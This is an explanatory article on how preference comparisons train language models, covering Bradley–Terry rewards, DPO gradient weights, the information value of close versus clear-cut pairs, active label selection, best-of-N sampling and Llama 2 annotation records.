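# Which preference comparisons carry information: close pairs, ties and graded margins

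## How a comparison between two responses trains a language model

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions from worked examples. Developers then adjust it through preference training, which uses comparisons between responses. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. Training on many thousands of pairs makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones and less likely to produce responses like the rejected ones. The best-known family of preference training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

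Comparisons are useful for training qualities that no single correct answer can capture. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that tone and politeness are hard to specify in a model answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal one. But some pairs are easier to judge than others. Nearly all annotators will prefer a careful explanation to a rude one-liner, but they will split when both responses are careful explanations. A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to decide which comparisons to pay for, and what to do with answers of "about equal".

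### Where the pairs come from

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily because each response appears in K − 1 of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in one batch. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

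Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several other formats. Annotators can score each response alone, say from 1 to 5, and the developer then pairs the top scorer with a lower one. Annotators can also place the two responses on a single scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale forces a choice. Some pairs need no judge, since a developer can match a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Whatever the format, developers most commonly keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength. Lambert also notes that both responses may be wrong, in which case the "preferred" label marks the less bad one.

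### From labels to rewards

Suppose a user asks whether a double dose of a common painkiller is safe after a few glasses of wine. Some people would want a chatbot to answer, and others would want it to send the user to a pharmacist. Response A explains the risk clearly and lists the warning signs. Response B gives the same advice with a little less detail. Response C is a curt refusal.

To turn labels on such responses into something a model can learn, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between the two scores:

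$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$. The function $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

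Suppose response A has a reward of 2.4, B has 2.2 and C has 0. A then beats B with probability σ(0.2) = 0.55 and beats C with probability σ(2.4) = 0.92. Suppose a fourth response rewords A without changing its content and also has a reward of 2.4. An annotator who must choose between it and A picks each half the time. That pair is a tie, though the formula has no separate outcome for ties. Other models give ties their own probability.

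The zero for C is a convention. Adding 10 to all the rewards would leave every probability unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level. The formula also makes a stronger assumption, that the 8% of comparisons C wins are noise around one shared scale of quality. But on a borderline medical question, an annotator who picks the refusal may hold a considered view that chatbots should not give such advice.

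A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take a language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number. They then minimise the reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $r_\phi$ for the reward it computes, $D$ for the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ for the preferred response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the gap. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label the annotator chose, so it is small when that probability is high and large when it is low. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features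 of the text, minimizing this loss amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

Once the reward model exists, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, the reference model. The scores are useful but imperfect. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of annotators in the group left out, about as well as one annotator predicts another.

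### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is dispensable. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the reinforcement learning step. If the aim is to maximise reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best possible language model $\pi^*$ has an exact formula:

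$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In it, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes $y$ in answer to $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the formula can run backwards, from probabilities to rewards:

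$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the change in each response's log-probability relative to the reference model. For a language model $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, call that change $s_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Putting $\beta$ times $s_\theta$ into the reward-model loss in place of the reward gives the DPO loss:

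$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, s_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward. It measures how far training has moved a response's probability from its value under the reference model, not the response's probability itself. Even if the reference model is far more likely to write A than C, both have an implicit reward of zero before training begins.

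With β = 0.1, an implicit gap of 2.4 between A and C means that the odds of A against C have grown by a factor of $e^{24}$, about 26 billion. This takes only a small change per token (a word or piece of a word), because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If A is 200 tokens long, an average rise of 0.12 in log-probability per token is enough.

### How hard each pair pushes

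Both losses have the form $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and the effect of a single pair follows from the derivative. Since $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$,

$$\frac{d}{du}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] = -\frac{\sigma'(u)}{\sigma(u)} = -\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

The chain rule then gives the change in DPO's parameters. For one pair, a step of gradient descent moves them in the direction

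$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $1-\sigma(u)$, the gradient weight, scales both changes and equals the probability the model had given to the opposite label. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

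For a reward model that has learned the rewards of A, B and C exactly, the weights are as follows.

| Pair | Gap | Chance that A wins | Weight if the label favours A | Weight if the label goes against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A and its reworded copy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Another label for A over C barely changes this model, because it already ranks the two correctly by a wide gap. A label for A over B changes it more than five times as much. The rare label for C over A has the largest weight, whether the labeler disagreed after careful thought or clicked the wrong response by mistake.

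The update also depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients, which the weight multiplies. In the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues describe, this gradient difference is the difference between the responses' features. If the network represents A and its reworded copy almost identically, the difference is close to zero, so the update is small even with a weight of 0.5.

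Repeated labels also balance out. Out of 100 annotators who compare A with B, about 55 favour A, and each of their labels widens the gap with weight 0.45. The other 45 favour B, and each of their labels narrows it with weight 0.55. The two totals are equal, so the gap settles at 0.2. When each pair has only one label, the balancing has to come from similar pairs, and a flexible model may not generalise from them. The weight on a single label never reaches zero, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO on this basis, because DPO in effect assumes that every pair has a clear winner, while annotators may have been unsure or nearly indifferent. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes training the language model until its implicit rewards match those of an explicit reward model, which gives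 the gap a finite target.

### Three measures of closeness

The gap computed by the model in training determines a pair's weight, but researchers often use a different gap to sort pairs into close and clear-cut. The rated gap comes from annotators' scores or grades, the reward-model gap from a separately trained reward model, and the implicit gap from the language model's own implicit reward. These gaps also have different units, so a rated gap of 3 points on a five-point scale is not the same as a gap of 3 in log-odds.

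The gap between two responses can be wide by two measures and zero by a third. Suppose an annotator scores A at 4 and C at 1, for a rated gap of 3, and a good reward model gives a gap of 2.4. At the first step of DPO, the language model is identical to its reference, so the implicit gap is exactly zero for this pair and every other pair in the dataset. Clear-cut pairs and ties therefore start with the same weight, 0.5. The implicit gap can also be wide when the rated gap is zero, for example when an annotator scores A and B both at 4 but the language model has learned from other pairs to favor detail.

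Such disagreement is common in real datasets. *Less is More* (2025) compared the gaps from an external reward model with implicit gaps from a small model after brief DPO training, and found minimal correlation on all four datasets it examined. Implicit gaps from different language models correlated highly with one another, so random error in the implicit measure is unlikely to explain the mismatch. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared implicit gaps with rated ones. The DPO variant that picked the preferred response most accurately matched the sizes of the rated gaps less closely than another variant did.

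A reward model and a language model sometimes even rank two responses in opposite orders. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a prompt that contains a film plot, the question "What are Zulu soldiers called?" and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the plot does not settle it. The plot does not settle it, but the reward model scored "Impis" 6.2 above the correct reply, and that score decided the label. The language model's own gap was −5.5, in favour of the correct reply. A logistic loss gives a gap of −5.5 a weight of 0.996, so the mislabelled pair would train the model towards the wrong answer with almost the maximum weight of 1. Such conflicts are not rare. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that a reward model's scores fail to support the label for 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets.

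DPO's implicit gap is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues calculated their number with the implicit reward of SimPO, a variant that has no reference model and averages the log-probability per token. They also explain apparently conflicting results in earlier work. Some researchers reported gains from selecting pairs with large gaps and others from selecting pairs with small ones, but the first group was measuring reward-model gaps and the second implicit gaps. A pair like A and C, which the reward model separates widely and the language model does not yet separate at all, meets both selection criteria.

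### Gap and margin term

Many papers call any of these gaps a "margin", and the same word has another meaning. A margin term is a number $m$ that developers subtract from the gap inside the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Developers choose the margin term $m$, while researchers measure the gap $u$. With the margin term, the weight becomes $1-\sigma(u-m)$, so a pair keeps more of its weight after the model has the order right. For A and C, which have a gap of 2.4, a margin term of 3 raises the weight from 0.08 to 0.65.

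Developers combine the two meanings of "margin" when they compute $m$ from a gap. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a large collection of responses scored by AI, trained a reward model with $m$ equal to the difference between the two scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with $m = 0$ for data that recorded only an order. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) does something similar for DPO, using an "offset" whose size depends on the strength of the preference. SimPO uses one constant for all pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses "margin" to mean the minimum rated gap a pair needs to be selected for training. Raising that minimum from one point to five reduced the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

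Cut-offs of this kind depend on a judgement about how useful close pairs like A and B are. *When Data is the Algorithm* argues that near-tied pairs give a weak signal and pull the model in incompatible directions, and discarding them as noise is a common rule of thumb. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) agrees that such pairs can destabilise training with a preference loss, but finds useful information in them when the model trains on them in another way. Once the model has learned the rewards, the gradient weight is larger for A and B than for A and C, but this doesn't settle the matter because nearly half of the labels on A and B will push the model in the wrong direction. A close pair has the least predictable label of any, which could make it either the most informative comparison an annotator can supply or the noisiest.

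## Statistical theory: how much one comparison can reveal

An annotator's choice between A and B is close to a coin flip, while the choice between A and C is nearly certain. Which label reveals more depends on what the developer wants to learn. Statistical measures of information differ in how they rank close and clear-cut pairs. The simplest calculations assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that each label is an independent draw from it. They define the gap as the true difference in reward.

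### Entropy

The entropy of a label measures how hard it is to predict. If A wins with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A label's entropy is highest at a tie, where it is one bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. It is 0.99 bits for a label on A and B, and 0.41 bits for a label on A and C. A developer who picks the pairs with the highest entropy will therefore pick those closest to a tie under the current reward model. This rule, called uncertainty sampling, is a common way to choose examples for labelling.

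But an unpredictable label may reveal nothing about quality, since an annotator who tosses a coin also produces one bit per label. Mutual information is more useful because it measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about a particular question. If a developer knows that two responses differ by 0.2 in reward but has no idea which is better, one label gives 0.007 bits towards the answer. If the responses differ by 2.4, it gives 0.59 bits, about 80 times as much. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a label can have maximum entropy yet carry no information about the rewards.

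### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. If each label has Fisher information $I$, $n$ labels give an estimate with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$.

When the unknown number is the gap between two particular responses, one label has information $p(1-p)$, which also peaks at a tie, where it equals 0.25. A hundred labels on A and B would estimate their gap with a standard error of 0.20, and a hundred labels on A and C with a standard error of 0.36. The estimate for the close pair is more precise but still too rough to show that A is better, because the gap is only 0.2. The gap between A and C is more than six standard errors from zero.

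A reward model does not estimate each gap separately. In the linear version that Liu and colleagues analyse, it learns a list of weights $\theta$, one for each feature of the text. If $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, then the gap is $\theta^\top z$, and one label contributes the matrix

$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

to the Fisher information about the weights. An informative pair therefore has an uncertain outcome and a large difference in features. With $z$ close to zero, A and its reworded copy provide almost no information.

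Among pairs with the same $z$, the information peaks at $p = 0.5$, but $z$ often grows with the gap. In the simplest case, responses differ in only one feature, such as the amount of useful detail, and each unit of it adds $\theta = 1$ to the reward. The gap then equals $z$, and the information about $\theta$ is $p(1-p)z^2$. This is about 0.01 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.20 at a gap of 1. It peaks at about 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, where $z\tanh(z/2) = 2$, and falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5. At the peak, the better response wins 92% of the time, and one label gives as much information as 44 labels at a gap of 0.2.

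With several features, a pair can be close in reward but far apart in content. One response might be much more detailed and the other much kinder, so that annotators split evenly. This pair has a large $z$ and the maximum $p(1-p)$, and labels on it show how much detail people will trade for kindness. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also recommends comparisons that cover a wide range of feature differences while keeping the differences in reward moderate. It notes that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner shows little about the ability of either.

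### How many votes it takes to find the winner

Sometimes a developer only wants to know which of two responses is better. One way to find out is to ask several annotators and take the majority. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, a normal approximation gives the number of votes as

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

For A and B, with $p = 0.55$, this comes to about 270 votes. For A and C, three votes are enough, and their majority is right 98% of the time. Among close pairs, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Xing proves that for every possible test, the number of labels must grow in proportion to one over the squared gap.

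| Gap | Chance that the better response wins | Entropy of a label (bits) | Information about the pair's own gap | Information about the weight of one feature | Votes for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | no winner to find |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | about 270 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 11 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 3 |
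| 5 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1 |

Few developers would buy 270 labels to settle such a slight difference between A and B. They can often get the answer more cheaply from other pairs. If B is worse only because it has less detail, labels on pairs that differ more in detail will train the reward model to score detail higher, and it will rank A above B without any labels on that pair. This works only if the same features matter in the same way across pairs.

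### Choosing a whole set of comparisons

The value of a label also depends on the labels a developer already has. For example, a thousand comparisons between responses that differ only in their level of detail leave the weight on kindness as uncertain as before. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, accounts for this by summing the information matrices of all the chosen comparisons and evaluating the total.

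The total information determines a confidence region, the set of weights that remain plausible given the data. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of this region by maximizing the determinant of the information matrix. If each of 100 labels adds one unit of information about either detail or kindness, a 99–1 split gives a determinant of 99 and an even split gives 2,500. A G-optimal design instead minimizes the largest uncertainty in the predicted gap across all candidate pairs.

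Shen and colleagues applied D-optimal design to the last layer of small neural reward models and compared it with other selection rules, for a total of eight. A larger reward model served as the annotator. Using two datasets and responses from three language models, they tested how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection gave better and more stable results than the other rules, including uncertainty sampling and a rule that picks the widest predicted gaps. In a two-dimensional illustration, uncertainty sampling repeatedly compared points of similar reward, and the widest-gap rule repeatedly chose extreme values. D-optimal selection chose varied points and used many of them as anchors, often comparing several points with the same one.

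### Getting every pair the right way round

D-optimal and G-optimal designs reduce uncertainty regardless of whether it could still change the ranking. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this wastes labels. They consider a fixed pool of pairs with a linear reward, and aim to correctly predict the better response in every pair, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from as few labels as possible.

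Suppose the estimate of one gap is 2.4 ± 1.5 and the estimate of another is 0.2 ± 0.5. G-optimal design would label the first pair next because its interval is wider. But that interval runs from 0.9 to 3.9, so the winner is already clear. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could still be better. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair next.

To turn this into a design, they divide the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap. Let $\lambda_z$ be the share of labels that goes to pair $z$, and let $H(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top$ be the average information per label. The best allocation achieves

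$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true weights. The numerator is the variance of the predicted gap, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. A gap of 0.2 thus has to be known 12 times as precisely as a gap of 2.4. The labels that supply this precision may come from other pairs with related features.

Because $\theta^*$ is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds, starting from an estimate given by a G-optimal warm-up. In each round it uses the latest estimate to choose which pairs to label, and it drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. The threshold halves from round to round, so the closest pairs stay longest. When no pairs remain, the algorithm collects a new label for every comparison it made in the main rounds and fits the final model to these new labels. It needs them because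 the confidence bound holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the fit.

With $m$ pairs in the pool and a smallest gap of $\Delta$, Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels is at most of order

$$(\rho^* + \rho_0)\,\ell\,\log(m\ell/\delta), \qquad \ell \approx \log(4/\Delta)$$

plus the cost of the warm-up and of rounding. Here $\ell$ is the number of rounds, and $\rho_0$ measures the labels needed to keep the estimates stable. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, whereas this bound is lower for pools that are easier to rank.

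They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed. Any successful method must distinguish the true weights from every alternative that would reverse at least one pair, and the closest such alternative determines the minimum. If no gap in the pool exceeds 2.4, this minimum is at least $0.61\,\rho^*\log(1/2.4\delta)$, so the leading term of the upper bound is nearly as low as it could be. If gaps reach 5, the factor falls from 0.61 to 0.05 and the guarantee is much looser.

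The constants, however, are large. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features and gaps of up to 1, the warm-up formula requires more than six million labels at 95% confidence. Zhao and Jun used 75 in their own test on a pool of that size.

They also offer a simpler greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of the interval's half-width minus the absolute estimated gap. In the example above, this value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the close pair and 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9 for the other. If $d$ pairs each depend on a separate feature, and all have a gap of 1 except one with a small gap $\epsilon$, a G-optimal method keeps labelling them all about equally and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$, because it stops labelling the easy pairs once their order is clear. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against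 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a public collection of human comparisons between chatbot responses. They trained a linear reward model on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model, adding 50 labels at a time, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

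In a further test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two large reward models judged the choices. The greedy rule did better than every alternative at all three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, which fits D-optimal selection's good results in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues did not test a rule like Zhao and Jun's.

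The synthetic test, run with a practical version of the round-based algorithm, shows how favoring close pairs can fail. The pool had 60 clear-cut pairs with varied features and 40 close pairs that nearly all tested the same feature difference. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the close pairs, which provided little information about the other features. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. The algorithm that also took account of the features settled the most.

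### Widening gaps by sampling more responses

Zhao and Jun take the pool of pairs as given, but developers can also change the pool. A common method is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest.

To see what this does, it helps to know what makes a pool easy to learn from. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive a bound of the form

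$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{gap}| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{C_n}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}$$

for every threshold $k$. The accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and $C_n$ shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. Wide gaps help because a moderate error in the estimated rewards won't reverse them. The other ingredient, connectivity ($\lambda_{\text{conn}}$), measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. It is low if two reward functions can agree on all the training pairs and still disagree on many test pairs.

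In a synthetic experiment, making rejected responses too easy or too hard to tell from good ones lowered connectivity, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. The team also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on the UltraFeedback test set. The model trained on SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit comments, had the smallest learned gaps of the four but the highest connectivity. It reached 78% accuracy, beating the models trained on Anthropic's data (74%) and on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF (75%). UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82%, but it had the advantage of matching the test set.

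The same team applied this theory to best-of-N data in a later paper. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, first consider a simplified version in which the rejected response is an independent sample from the same language model. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. If $y$ is better than $y'$, the gap that a reward model learns from unlimited data is

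$$r(y) - r(y') = N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + B_N$$

where the remainder $B_N$ stays bounded as $N$ grows. When no single response is very probable, this is close to $(N-1)\log\big(F(y)/F(y')\big)$. A response at the 90th percentile and one at the median then have a gap of 0.6 when $N = 2$ and of 8.8 when $N = 16$. The two texts are the same in both cases, and so is the judge's opinion of them. The developer's choice of $N$ has turned a fairly close pair into an extremely clear-cut one.

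The gap between two responses also depends on the language model that writes them, called the base distribution. The gap widens when the model produces more responses whose quality lies between theirs. If a correct solution sits at the 90th percentile and a near miss at the 80th, each unit of $N$ adds 0.12 to their gap. If more responses fall between them, so that the near miss drops to the median, each unit adds 0.59.

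When $N$ is large, the chosen responses all come from the top of the range, so the data contain few comparisons among middling responses, and connectivity can fall exponentially with $N$. If the rejected response is the worst of $N$, nearly every comparison is between the very best and the very worst responses.

The best $N$ therefore depends on how many labels the developer can collect. In synthetic data, a large $N$ gave the best accuracy when labels were few, but with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to ten percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. Using $N = 16$ took a quarter of the pairs but twice as many generated responses, and the judge had to find the best of 16 each time. On these prompts, smaller values of $N$ caught up as data grew but never overtook the larger ones.

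Pukdee and colleagues also changed the base distribution directly, by making responses in a chosen quality range more or less frequent. For safety data, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. This fits the theory, since mediocre responses lie between harmful and acceptable ones. For school mathematics problems, adding top-scoring solutions also lowered accuracy.

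The gap formula is only approximate for the data that developers use. In that data, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same batch, and a consistent judge prefers the better one with probability 1, so only the network's limits stop the learned gap from widening. If rewards are bounded, the result approaches the formula as $N$ grows.

### Differences that annotators overlook

All these calculations treat an even split as a sign of similar quality. Suppose a fifth response, D, repeats A's advice on painkillers but gives a dangerous maximum dose. On reflection, people would rate A 2.4 higher. In a hurry, most would not notice the dose, and A might win only 55% of the time. The estimated Bradley–Terry gap would then be 0.2, the same as between A and B.

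Xing separates the two cases by giving each comparison its own level of attention:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the gap after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the annotator's judgement reflects, and $\eta$ is any lean towards one response for other reasons, such as its format. For A and D, $\beta$ is 1/12 and $\eta$ is zero. The Fisher information about the true gap becomes $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, so a label on this pair has 1/144 of the information that the same split would have under full attention. Ordinary labels depend only on the combined quantity on the right-hand side, so no number of them can show whether a pair is close or has a hidden difference.

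If D also sounds more confident, which shifts the log-odds by 0.5 in its favour, A wins 43% of the time, and adding votes makes the panel more likely to pick the dangerous answer. Better checking, for instance with a dosage table or more time for each comparison, would help more than extra votes.

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, the best of three responses beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The Bradley–Terry model has to fit all three results with one score per response, and it ranks the middle response first.

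Real votes show some evidence of such misfits. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two language models, and found that no single score per language model could explain the results (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the evidence for it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from different users and prompts could produce the same pattern, so inattention is not necessarily the cause.

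Response times may help tell close pairs from hidden differences. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps. But judging bars is much simpler than judging medical advice, and a hurried reader could also answer quickly on a pair like A and D.

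The vote counts also assume that each label is an independent draw. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. If 45% of people sincerely prefer B, 270 votes will establish what the majority prefers, but the minority's votes are not mistakes. Zhao and Jun's theory also relies on repeated labels, but their experiment used Anthropic's dataset, which has one fixed label per pair. The experiment could therefore test which pairs to pick, but not whether repeated labels on a close pair are worth the money.

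### Ranking accuracy and the trained model

Zhao and Jun give a wrong prediction on A and B the same weight as one on A and C. But a user who receives the response that the reward model prefers loses 0.2 in reward from the first mistake and 2.4 from the second. Other theorists measure this lost reward, called regret. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves sharper bounds on regret when, for most prompts, the best response wins with a probability well above one half.

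Zhao and Jun object that the measure of regret used in earlier work on label selection checks only whether the reward model picks the best response. A model could pick the best of three responses every time and still rank the other two in the wrong order. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the language model may rarely produce the best response and has to learn from differences among the ones it does produce. Their objection does not imply that every pair deserves equal weight, least of all pairs of near-duplicates.

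Neither theory covers the trained language model. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects it, and Pukdee and colleagues deliberately stop at the reward model to study the data separately from the model's behaviour. Pukdee and colleagues also cite findings that a reward with high variance across responses trains a language model more effectively. Ranking accuracy cannot measure that variance, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. In reinforcement learning, however, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the language model close to its reference.

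## Annotation records: what people do with close pairs

Statistical theory treats a label as a random draw whose odds depend mainly on the gap between the two responses. Real labels also depend on the options annotators can choose from, the instructions they follow and their own tastes. Several developers have published enough about their annotation projects to show how people handle close pairs.

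### Accuracy by strength grade

The best-known record comes from Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open-weight language models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and picked one. They could not declare a tie, but they graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each batch for testing.

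Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
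| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Both models did little better than chance on the closest pairs, which were also common. The safety model's overall accuracy is lower than its accuracy on "slightly better" pairs, which is possible only if pairs with the lowest grade outnumbered those with the top two grades combined.

Meta trained both reward models on pairs of every grade, and the table shows only how they performed on test pairs. It does not show how they would have performed if Meta had left the close pairs out of training, so these figures do not prove that close pairs are useless for training.

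Low accuracy can also come from noisy labels or from a weak model. Suppose a single label on a close pair matches the majority view 55% of the time, and the reward model matches it 97% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model will agree with only 54.7% of the labels. It would agree with about as many if the labels matched the majority view 75% of the time and the model only 59%. In the second case, the close pairs would contain a lot of information that the model had failed to learn.

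Touvron and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to annotators' subjectivity and to the subtle details that separate similar responses. They report that annotators agreed with each other more often on distinct pairs, but give no figures. They also say that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for improving the chatbot, but this judgement cannot be tested with the data in the table.

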